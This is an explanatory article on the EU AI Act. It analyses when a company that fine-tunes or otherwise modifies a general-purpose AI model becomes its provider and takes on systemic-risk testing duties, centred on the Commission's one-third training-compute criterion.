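# When fine-tuning or modifying an AI model makes a company responsible for systemic-risk testing in the EU

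## The duty to test advanced AI models and who counts as a model's provider

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU must document them. Companies that supply the most capable ones must also test them for dangers to the public at large and reduce any they find.

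These duties fit most easily on a company that trains a model from scratch and then sells access to it. But in much commercial development, a firm downloads a powerful model whose weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, trains it further on its own data, renames it and sells the result in Europe. This raises the question of who must test the new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. The original developer may never have seen the changed version, and the firm that changed it may have no experience of such tests. If the law holds neither of them responsible for the changed version, nobody has to test it.

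A case from March 2026 comes close to this pattern. After users spotted references to Kimi, the coding-tool company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much computation on its changes as Moonshot had used on the original. Cursor first trained the model further on a mix of data heavy in computer code, then trained it at large scale by trial and reward (Rush, *A technical report on Composer 2*). Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through another company's hosted platform, under a commercial partnership. Robinson's ratio is not enough to determine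 whether EU law required anyone to test Composer 2 for large-scale dangers, because that depends on the absolute amount of computation and on whether Cursor supplied the model in the EU.

### Two tiers of duty

The lower tier applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies;
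- give information about the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the higher tier. Article 53 requires providers to record their test results, but not to look for dangerous capabilities.

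That duty applies to the higher tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires their providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A provider can show that it meets these duties by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

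The boundary between the tiers depends on a model's capabilities, and the Act uses training computation as a proxy for them. *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies using a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Because this is hard to measure directly, *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

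A provider whose model reaches the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model is exceptionally not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding document on how the Commission reads the Act, add that a provider cannot escape classification by pointing to its safeguards, since a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continuous assessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because training compute is counted cumulatively, a provider that starts below 10^25 has to keep tracking its total as it trains the model further.

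For the lower tier, the Commission uses a much smaller threshold, generally treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, however much computation went into training it.

### What makes a company a provider

All of these duties fall on the model's "provider". Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, that is, supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.

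The Commission reads the second part broadly. A company places a model on the market when it offers the model for download, sells access through an API or builds it into a chatbot or phone app. Even purely internal use counts if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights. The company can be based anywhere. If company A commissions a model from company B and markets it, A is the provider. A also remains the provider, rather than company C, if it uploads its model to a repository that C runs.

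A firm can become a provider without changing the model. If a developer outside the EU releases a model but clearly excludes its use in the EU, and another firm builds it into a product and sells it there, the Commission considers the second firm the model's provider. Without that exclusion, the developer would be the provider.

### The gap in the statute

The first part of the definition is hard to apply to a firm that further trains someone else's model. Whether the firm has "developed" a model depends on whether the result is a new model or an altered version of the old one, and the articles of the Act contain no test for telling the two apart.

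Two of the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles, address modified models. *Recital 97* states that models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data or feedback. Under *Recital 109*, a provider's obligations in such a case "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". The provider could, for example, add information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation. Recital 109 also excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research from providers' obligations.

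Read literally, recital 97 could make everyone who fine-tunes a model and sells it under a new name a provider. A firm that taught a systemic-risk model to write customer-service emails in the house style would then have to carry out the full programme of adversarial testing. On the opposite reading, a fine-tuned model always remains the original provider's model, so a firm could train it to be far better at cyberattacks without having to test it. Recital 109 counts against applying this second reading without exception, because limiting modifiers' obligations makes sense only if some modifiers have obligations. But it doesn't specify which modifiers do. It is also unclear how a provider would "limit" a safety test to a modification when the whole resulting model might be dangerous.

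The European Commission acknowledged in its Guidelines that the Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The law firm Orrick likewise observed in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not address who is responsible for compliance after a modification. Legislators did write such a rule for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" of a system as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Article 25 governs when another company takes over as provider of a high-risk AI system, such as certain biometric tools. Neither provision extends to general-purpose AI models as such.

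The Commission's Guidelines fill the gap with a numerical criterion based on computation. They do not bind courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the Guidelines, only a downstream modifier, meaning an actor distinct from the original provider and not acting for it, can become a new provider by changing a model. If the original provider continues developing its own model, or has someone do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the original provider's duties continue. It can be difficult to tell whether a customer is a downstream modifier when it fine-tunes a model through a hosted service and never holds the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and regards control over the weights as a potentially important factor.

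### Changing a model and changing the product around it

Developers have several ways of modifying a model, which differ a good deal in cost and in effect.

- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the training on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The developer adjusts the weights until the model's answers come closer to the examples.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It suits work that a computer can check, such as programming.
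- **Low-rank adaptation** leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on. For a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the developer trains two thin tables B and A and uses W + BA in place of W. If B has eight columns and A eight rows, they hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% of the original.
- **Distillation** trains one model, often a smaller one, to reproduce the behaviour of another.
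- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them, and may need no further training.
- **Pruning** removes weights or whole components that contribute little, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run.
- **Quantisation** stores each weight less precisely, say in 4 bits of memory instead of 16, and usually alters behaviour only slightly.

Each of these produces a different set of weights, or other numbers that serve the same function. Writing long instructions for a model, connecting it to a search engine or letting it run programs in a loop leaves the weights unchanged, even though the resulting product may do far more than the model alone. Recital 97 makes the same distinction, under which a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The company that adds them is ordinarily the provider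 of a system, subject to any duties the Act attaches to systems, and does not become the provider of the model by adding them.

This is legally convenient, but added tools can still cause harm. The original provider must account for the risks they create, because Article 55 requires it to assess systemic risks from the use of its model as well as from its development.

### Dates, and the 2026 amendment

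The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, according to the Commission, the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical talks with them about how they assess and reduce risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

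Shortly before the enforcement powers began, the European Union amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the rules for models. After Article 50, the next provision it amends is a paragraph of Article 56 on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, so Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged.

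The legislators could have specified when a modifier becomes the provider of a model, but did not. In the same regulation, they expanded Article 25, the rule for high-risk systems. When a new company takes over as provider of such a system, the initial provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. They did not add a matching duty to Chapter V for the initial provider of a general-purpose AI model to help a company that modifies it.

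The statute sets no rule on this question, and three positions have formed. The Commission treats modifiers as providers "only in exceptional circumstances" (*General FAQ*), namely when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Critics want the duty to test to depend on how a modification changes a model's capabilities. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's own research service, develops a similar idea. A third group would keep testing mainly with the original developer, arguing that it knows the model best and can examine in advance what others are likely to do with it.

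## The Commission's view: one third of the original training compute

In Section 3.2 of the Guidelines, the Commission starts from the EU's rules on ordinary products. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on those rules, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. By the same reasoning, the Commission sees no need for every modification of a general-purpose AI model to make the modifier a provider.

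### The test and the indicator

In the Commission's view, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A significant change in any one of these is enough. For instance, a modification that made a model much better at finding flaws in software could count even if the model's range of tasks stayed the same.

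"Significant" is hard to apply without a measure, so the Commission adds an "indicative criterion": whether the modifier used more than a third as much training compute as went into the original model. A modifier would work through it in this order:

1. If the modifier knows the original model's training compute, or the Commission can expect it to know, the line is a third of that figure.
2. If the modifier does not know the figure but can estimate it with the methods in the Guidelines' annex, the line is a third of the estimate.
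3. If it can do neither, a fixed line applies. For a systemic-risk model this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fixed thresholds apply only as a last resort, though some summaries present them as the general rule. *General Purpose AI Models and EU AI Act*, a page by the German testing and certification company DEKRA, misstates them as 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, three times the correct values.

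It is less clear whether compute alone determines if a change is significant. In Section 2.1 of the Guidelines, on which models are general-purpose, the Commission says that a model above the compute threshold may fall outside the definition and a model below it may fall inside. Section 3.2, on modifiers, lists no such exceptions and gives no worked examples. Orrick reads the compute criterion as one sign among several, so something other than compute could also show a significant change. On that reading, a company that used 1% of the original compute and gave a model a dangerous new capability would become its provider. The Commission takes a narrower view in its general FAQ, where it writes that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

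Orrick's reading fits the Guidelines better, because the Commission states the test first and calls the number only indicative. But the Commission gives no other indicator, so a firm well below the threshold has little way of knowing that it might still be a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page summarising the document, says only that minor changes do not trigger the duties.

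### A worked example

For many language models, the annex allows a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are for the forward pass, in which the model reads the token and predicts the next one, and about four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so their developers have to count the operations per pass directly.

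For example, training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold for systemic-risk models. One third of that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each further token takes 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so a modifier reaches the one-third threshold after training on 5 trillion more tokens.

The annex also has a formula based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips.

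An ordinary fine-tune uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Training the same model on 100 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP (about 135 chip-hours), or roughly 0.0007% of the original compute. A firm would have to do the equivalent of 50,000 such fine-tunes to reach the threshold.

If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the line falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. The effect of the fallback varies a good deal with the model, as a comparison of three dense models with 15 trillion training tokens each makes plain:

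| Parameters | Original compute (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Further tokens to reach it | Fallback line (FLOP) | Further tokens to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 690 billion |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 trillion |

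The fallback is stricter in every row. It is by far the strictest for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is near the top of the lower tier but is held to a threshold that the Commission derived from the smallest general-purpose models. A modifier who knows that model's original training compute can train on 63 times as much text before becoming a provider as a modifier who doesn't.

Modifiers therefore have good reason to find out the figure. They can count the parameters of an open-weight model themselves, so they only need the developer to have disclosed the number of training tokens. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a hosted service may know neither number.

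### The Commission's reasons

The Commission's case for using compute rests largely on convenience, which matters when many firms have to work out whether a rule applies to them. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They usually know it before training because they have to budget for the chips. A modifier can therefore tell in advance whether the planned training will bring provider duties. Under a rule based on changed behaviour, it would have to train and test the model first. A Commission spokesperson similarly called the threshold for general-purpose models fairly straightforward for companies to assess, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

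The Commission had also considered benchmarks and other capability tests, but in its April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office judged them "still too immature" to serve as reliable criteria for deciding which models are general-purpose. It called compute an imperfect proxy but the best available for legal certainty. In the final text, the Commission still acknowledges that the proxy is imperfect, undertakes to look for other criteria that smaller firms could apply with relative ease, and leaves open the use of benchmarks later.

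It chose a relative line for reasons of equal treatment. Training a large model on a given text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text, in proportion to the number of parameters. Under a single fixed line, the same fine-tuning data could make one firm a provider and leave another free, only because the first had picked a larger model. With a relative line the number of parameters cancels out:

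(6 × P × D_modification) ÷ (6 × P × D_original) = D_modification ÷ D_original

For dense models, a modifier then meets the criterion if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. This is why all three models in the table reach the threshold at 5 trillion tokens. The Commission adds that the rule should not discourage firms from working with small models. Small models have a lower threshold, but modifying them also takes less compute.

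This argument holds for model size, but the criterion treats models differently if their developers used different amounts of data. Two models in the Guidelines' annex illustrate this. Model D has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, while Model E has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion. A firm that trained each of them on 8 trillion more tokens would become the provider of the modified Model D, whose threshold is 6 trillion, but not of the modified Model E, whose threshold is 12 trillion. One could defend the difference by arguing that new data changes a heavily trained model less, but the Commission does not make that argument.

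The next step is to explain why a modifier above the line should have the duties of a provider, and here the Commission gives a separate reason for each group of duties:

- The changed properties of the model may matter to the authorities and to companies that build on it, which justifies requiring documentation.
- So large a modification will probably have used a lot of data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.
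- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified one can be expected to pose significantly different systemic risk, and the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" that change in its own risk assessment. This justifies applying Article 55 to the modifier.

The third reason matters most for safety testing. A careful original provider will consider what customers are likely to do with its model, but no developer can test in advance a model that someone else will produce by training on trillions of tokens of unknown data. Only the modifier has that model and knows what went into it. If the law left the duty with the original provider alone, that provider would have to assess a model it has never seen.

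The argument is convincing for modifications above the one-third threshold, but it does not establish that the original provider can foresee the effects of every modification below it. The Guidelines also do not name anyone as responsible for a model modified with less than a third of the original training compute. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, except possibly where the modifier markets the model under its own name, an exception the Blue Guide suggests.

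The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". In the draft, the AI Office assumed that, as of April 2025, no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. Firms were using more and more compute to modify models, so the Commission expected more of them to become providers over time. Cursor's Composer 2 suggests that this has already begun. If Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base model, as Lee Robinson's figure implies, its modification used nine times the one-third threshold.

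None of these reasons explains why the fraction is a third rather than a tenth or a half. The Commission writes that it expects a modification of that size to display a significant change, but it cites no measurements. It also could not take a number from its own research service's study. In that study, Pacchiardi and colleagues treated compute as one of several proxies that are easier to run than behavioural tests, recommended experiments to test how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour, and left the threshold to policy and law.

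### What counts as compute

The result of the one-third calculation depends on what counts as "training compute", which Annex A.1 of the Guidelines defines in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a systemic-risk model, and for working out whether a model is one, it is the cumulative compute, which as a general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The cumulative definition is broader mainly because it includes compute used to produce training data.

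Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. Under the cumulative definition, a developer must count the compute used to generate this data, including any examples it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find those 10. It doesn't count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

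The Commission also leaves out:

- evaluations and adversarial tests, which measure a model without improving it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only because people learn from them;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers;
- repeated calculations that a developer does only to save memory.

In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a "parent" model. The compute spent on training the parent does not count. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by its AI Act Service Desk, confirm this for synthetic data in general. Without the exclusion, any model distilled from the 400-billion-parameter example would exceed 10^25 FLOP from the parent's training compute alone. But generating the data can still take a lot of compute.

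Suppose a firm generates a trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model and trains the 8-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 7% of the small model's original compute. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 111%. It requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, but the model running them is 50 times the size. Under the cumulative definition, the firm would be far above the one-third threshold. However, the narrow definition applies because the small model is not a systemic-risk model, and on its natural reading the firm stays far below the threshold.

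When a developer merges models, the training compute behind all the combined weights counts toward the merged model's cumulative total. For example, merging two separately trained models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each gives a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This total shows which tier the merged model is in, but not whether the developer has become a provider. That depends on the compute used for the modification, and the Guidelines do not specify whether this includes the second model's training or only the averaging of the weights. If only the averaging counts, no merger will reach a third of the original model's training compute, because averaging takes almost no compute. If the second model's training counts too, the merger in this example reaches 100%.

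In reinforcement learning, the compute used for weight updates counts under either definition. The compute used to generate the model's attempts at its tasks clearly counts under the cumulative definition, because those attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data, including discarded samples.

It is unclear whether the attempts count under the narrow definition, because the Guidelines do not mention them. The Commission treats generating synthetic data as separate from training on it. By the same logic, the attempts only produce data, and the later passes are what update the parameters. But the attempts are also part of the training loop, and without them there would be nothing to update from. The April 2025 draft named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an activity carried out "as part of the training" and listed synthetic data separately,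 although it was discussing cumulative compute. Excluding the attempts fits the words "directly contributing" slightly better, but a firm could not rely on that reading with much confidence.

Whether the generated attempts count can decide whether a modifier exceeds the one-third threshold. Suppose the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a modifier has the model generate 12 trillion tokens of attempts, selects 3 trillion and trains on those. The training uses 20% of the original compute. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so it adds about 27%, for a total of 47%. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier counts both and exceeds the threshold. If the original is in the lower tier, the modifier exceeds it only if the attempts count.

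The cumulative definition applies to the original model's compute as well, and this complicates the estimate for outsiders. An estimate from the published number of pre-training tokens misses whatever the original developer spent on private synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The modifier will then set its line too low. That is the safer direction for the public, but it may lead a firm to take on duties it does not have. (The annex allows estimates a 30% margin of error.)

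Orrick also noted that the Guidelines do not specify whether a modifier's successive changes are added together, and advised firms to keep a running total in case they are. The question is harder when several firms modify a model in turn. If one firm trains the 15-trillion-token model on 4 trillion more tokens and a second firm trains the result on another 4 trillion, the first adds 27% to the training of the model it received and the second adds 21%. Neither crosses the one-third threshold, although the final model has had 53% more training than the original.

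### From the April 2025 draft to the final text

The AI Office consulted on its draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The draft already used one third, but applied it to the legal thresholds rather than to the original model's training compute. The threshold for a general-purpose model was then 10^22 FLOP, so a modifier would have become a provider at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For systemic-risk models, the corresponding figure was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

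Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a side-by-side comparison of the two texts, wrongly describes the draft as using a third of the original model's compute. The draft's phrase, a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", is easy to misread, but the fixed figures in brackets after it make the meaning clear.

The final text is far more lenient, especially in the lower tier. Under the draft, a firm that trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens would have become a provider with documentation duties, but the final text lets it train on up to 5 trillion tokens before that happens. The change is partly due to the increase in the general-purpose threshold to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission explained that several of the models behind the old figure were research models from non-commercial groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover. For systemic-risk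 models, the final text keeps the draft's fixed threshold as the fallback.

The Commission also softened the legal effect of exceeding the threshold. A modifier above it was "presumed" to be the provider in the draft, but the final text treats the threshold as an indication. Orrick noted that the comparable rule on general-purpose models no longer contains presumptions.

The final Section 3.2 omits one safeguard that was in the draft. The draft would have presumed a modifier to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original was below 10^25 FLOP, the modification took the total above it, and the modifier could be expected to know the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed such a model, since the original provider had no duty to do so. Under the final text, a firm that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 9 × 10^24 produces a model of 1.1 ×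 10^25, but it has added only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third indicator does not make it a provider. This narrow gap affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier has to add more than a third to reach 10^25 and so becomes a provider anyway. Within it, the Commission would have to rely on the general test of significant change or designate the model.

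The largest change of principle from the draft to the final text is that the original developer's own modifications can no longer create a distinct model. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's explanation of the draft, gave the threshold for such modifications as 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the same as for outsiders. For systemic-risk duties, the draft set it at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Section 2.2 of the final text, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and everything the provider later does to the model, or has someone do on its behalf, belongs to the same model.

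The European Commission explained the choice in its Service Desk answers. Developers constantly make small changes to models already on the market, and sometimes give a new name to a version with more extensive further training. The Commission found it hard, given current understanding, to separate changes that matter from those that do not. For legal certainty, it therefore treats all versions that one provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model "for now". So a release that the developer advertises as new may legally be an old model, and outsiders may need unpublished training details to tell.

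The original developer must still test a heavily retrained version, because the duties under Article 55 run throughout the lifecycle of a systemic-risk model. If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, a new release by its developer from the same pre-training run may share its grace period until August 2027, but an outside company that significantly changes the model seems to get no such delay. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concluded that the rules should apply to such companies from 2 August 2025, though the law firm expected difficulties in practice.

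### Legal status and revision

The Commission approved the content of the Guidelines on 18 July 2025, when they were formally still a draft, and reportedly adopted them on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers them in 24 languages. Paragraph numbers differ between the July text and the adopted version, and some cross-references within the July text are off by three paragraphs, so it is safer to cite either version by section number.

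The Guidelines are not binding, even after adoption, so the EU courts are free to reject the one-third criterion if a company challenges a decision against it. Staying below one third does not fully protect a company either, because the Commission reserves the right to assess each case individually and could try to show that a modification below the threshold significantly changed the model. The Guidelines also cover only the AI Act, so staying below one third is no defence under EU rules on liability for harm the company's model causes.

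The European Commission could change the one-third threshold without new legislation. Under Section 6 of the Guidelines, it will review them when experience with compliance and enforcement, court rulings, or developments in technology and the market make this necessary, and it may then amend or withdraw them.

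## What a modifier must do once it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it mostly has to do paperwork, which Section 3.2.1 of the European Commission's Guidelines limits to the modification. The company must document its changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. If the modified model is a systemic-risk model, the company must do all this and also comply with Article 55.

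### Three ways into Article 55

The most direct way to become the provider of a systemic-risk model is to modify a model that already has that status. If the changes are large enough to make the modifier a provider, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier doesn't have to show or measure anything for the presumption to apply, because the new model takes its status from the original.

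A company can also start from a model below 10^25 FLOP and raise its total training compute above that threshold. The Guidelines' section on modifiers of systemic-risk models doesn't mention this possibility, but it follows from two other provisions. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, bases its presumption of systemic risk on a model's cumulative training compute, and Annex A.1 of the Guidelines requires a developer that builds on existing weights to count the compute that went into them. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 5 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the modified model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. The modification is also 83% of the original compute, well above the one-third threshold, so the modifier is a provider.

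The two tests can also give different results, as in the earlier example where a modifier added 22% to the original compute. Even an increase of about 11% can be enough. If the original model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, adding 1 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The model then passes the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, but under the one-third indicator the modifier doesn't become a provider who would have to test it. This is an interpretation of the provisions read together, since the Guidelines don't discuss such a case.

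The Commission might try to close this gap through an individual assessment, without changing the Guidelines. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission judges case by case how much modification amounts to a significant change. It could argue that a model's move into the higher tier is in itself a significant change in systemic risk. That argument seems weak if compute is the only evidence, because 11% more training may hardly affect what the model can do. It would be much stronger if test results showed a new dangerous capability.

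Designation is of limited help here. The Commission can use it to put a model in the systemic-risk tier, but this model is already presumed to belong there. The model lacks a provider, and a designation decision doesn't turn a company into one. The Commission would still need to find that the modifier had significantly changed the model. It would also have to discover the model itself, since a company that doesn't regard itself as a provider has no reason to notify anyone.

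The gap may be smaller in practice than it looks. The Commission accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, so if a provider reports 9.5 × 10^24, the actual figure could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. An original model this close to the threshold may already be over it, in which case its own provider has duties under Article 55.

The third way a model can become subject to Article 55 is designation by the Commission, which matters more for a modifier that is already a provider but whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP. For example, a company that adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier table exceeds the one-third threshold and becomes a provider, but the total is only 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission may still designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who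 advise the AI Office. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the assessment is an overall one that also considers the number of users and the model's autonomy.

### Notification and contesting the classification

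*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan their compute before training, the Commission expects them to notify it before training ends if they can foresee crossing the threshold. A modifier that books chips for a 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP run on the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example already knows that it will exceed the one-third threshold of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

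In Section 2.3.2 of the Guidelines, the European Commission asks that the notification state the amount of compute that triggered the duty to notify, in FLOP and to two significant figures, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. A modifier of a systemic-risk model would presumably report the compute used for the modification (1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in this example). A modifier that pushed a smaller model over the threshold reports the cumulative total.

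A provider that disagrees with the classification can contest it in the same notification, usually by arguing that the model doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and methods, and the tools the model is expected to use.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and the standard is high. The Commission asks whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which would help the modifier whose total was 1.1 × 10^25 more than one whose total was five times that.

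Modifiers may have better arguments than original developers that their model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and a modifier may have started from a model that was among the most advanced two years earlier. Or it may have trained the model so heavily on one field that it got worse at most others. The second argument may not be enough, because a model that is mediocre at most tasks could still be dangerous if it is good at breaking into computer networks.

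A modifier cannot use safeguards as an argument at this stage, even if they are only planned. If it promises to filter requests about weapons, for example, it can count the filter later as part of the risk reduction that Article 55 requires.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the provider has been subject to Article 55 since the model first met the condition. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the underlying facts change substantially. A modifier that keeps training its model could easily have to do so.

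A provider whose model the Commission designates under Annex XIII has duties only from when it learns of the decision. It must wait at least six months to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons. But if the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

### The duties in practice

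Article 55 states a provider's duties only briefly, and the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detail. The Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply. The Commission expects a modifier that doesn't sign the Code to explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and warns that such a modifier may get more requests for information and for access to the model.

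A signatory first needs a written framework for managing systemic risk, which it must approve within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. This is a tight schedule for a company that has only fine-tuned other people's models.

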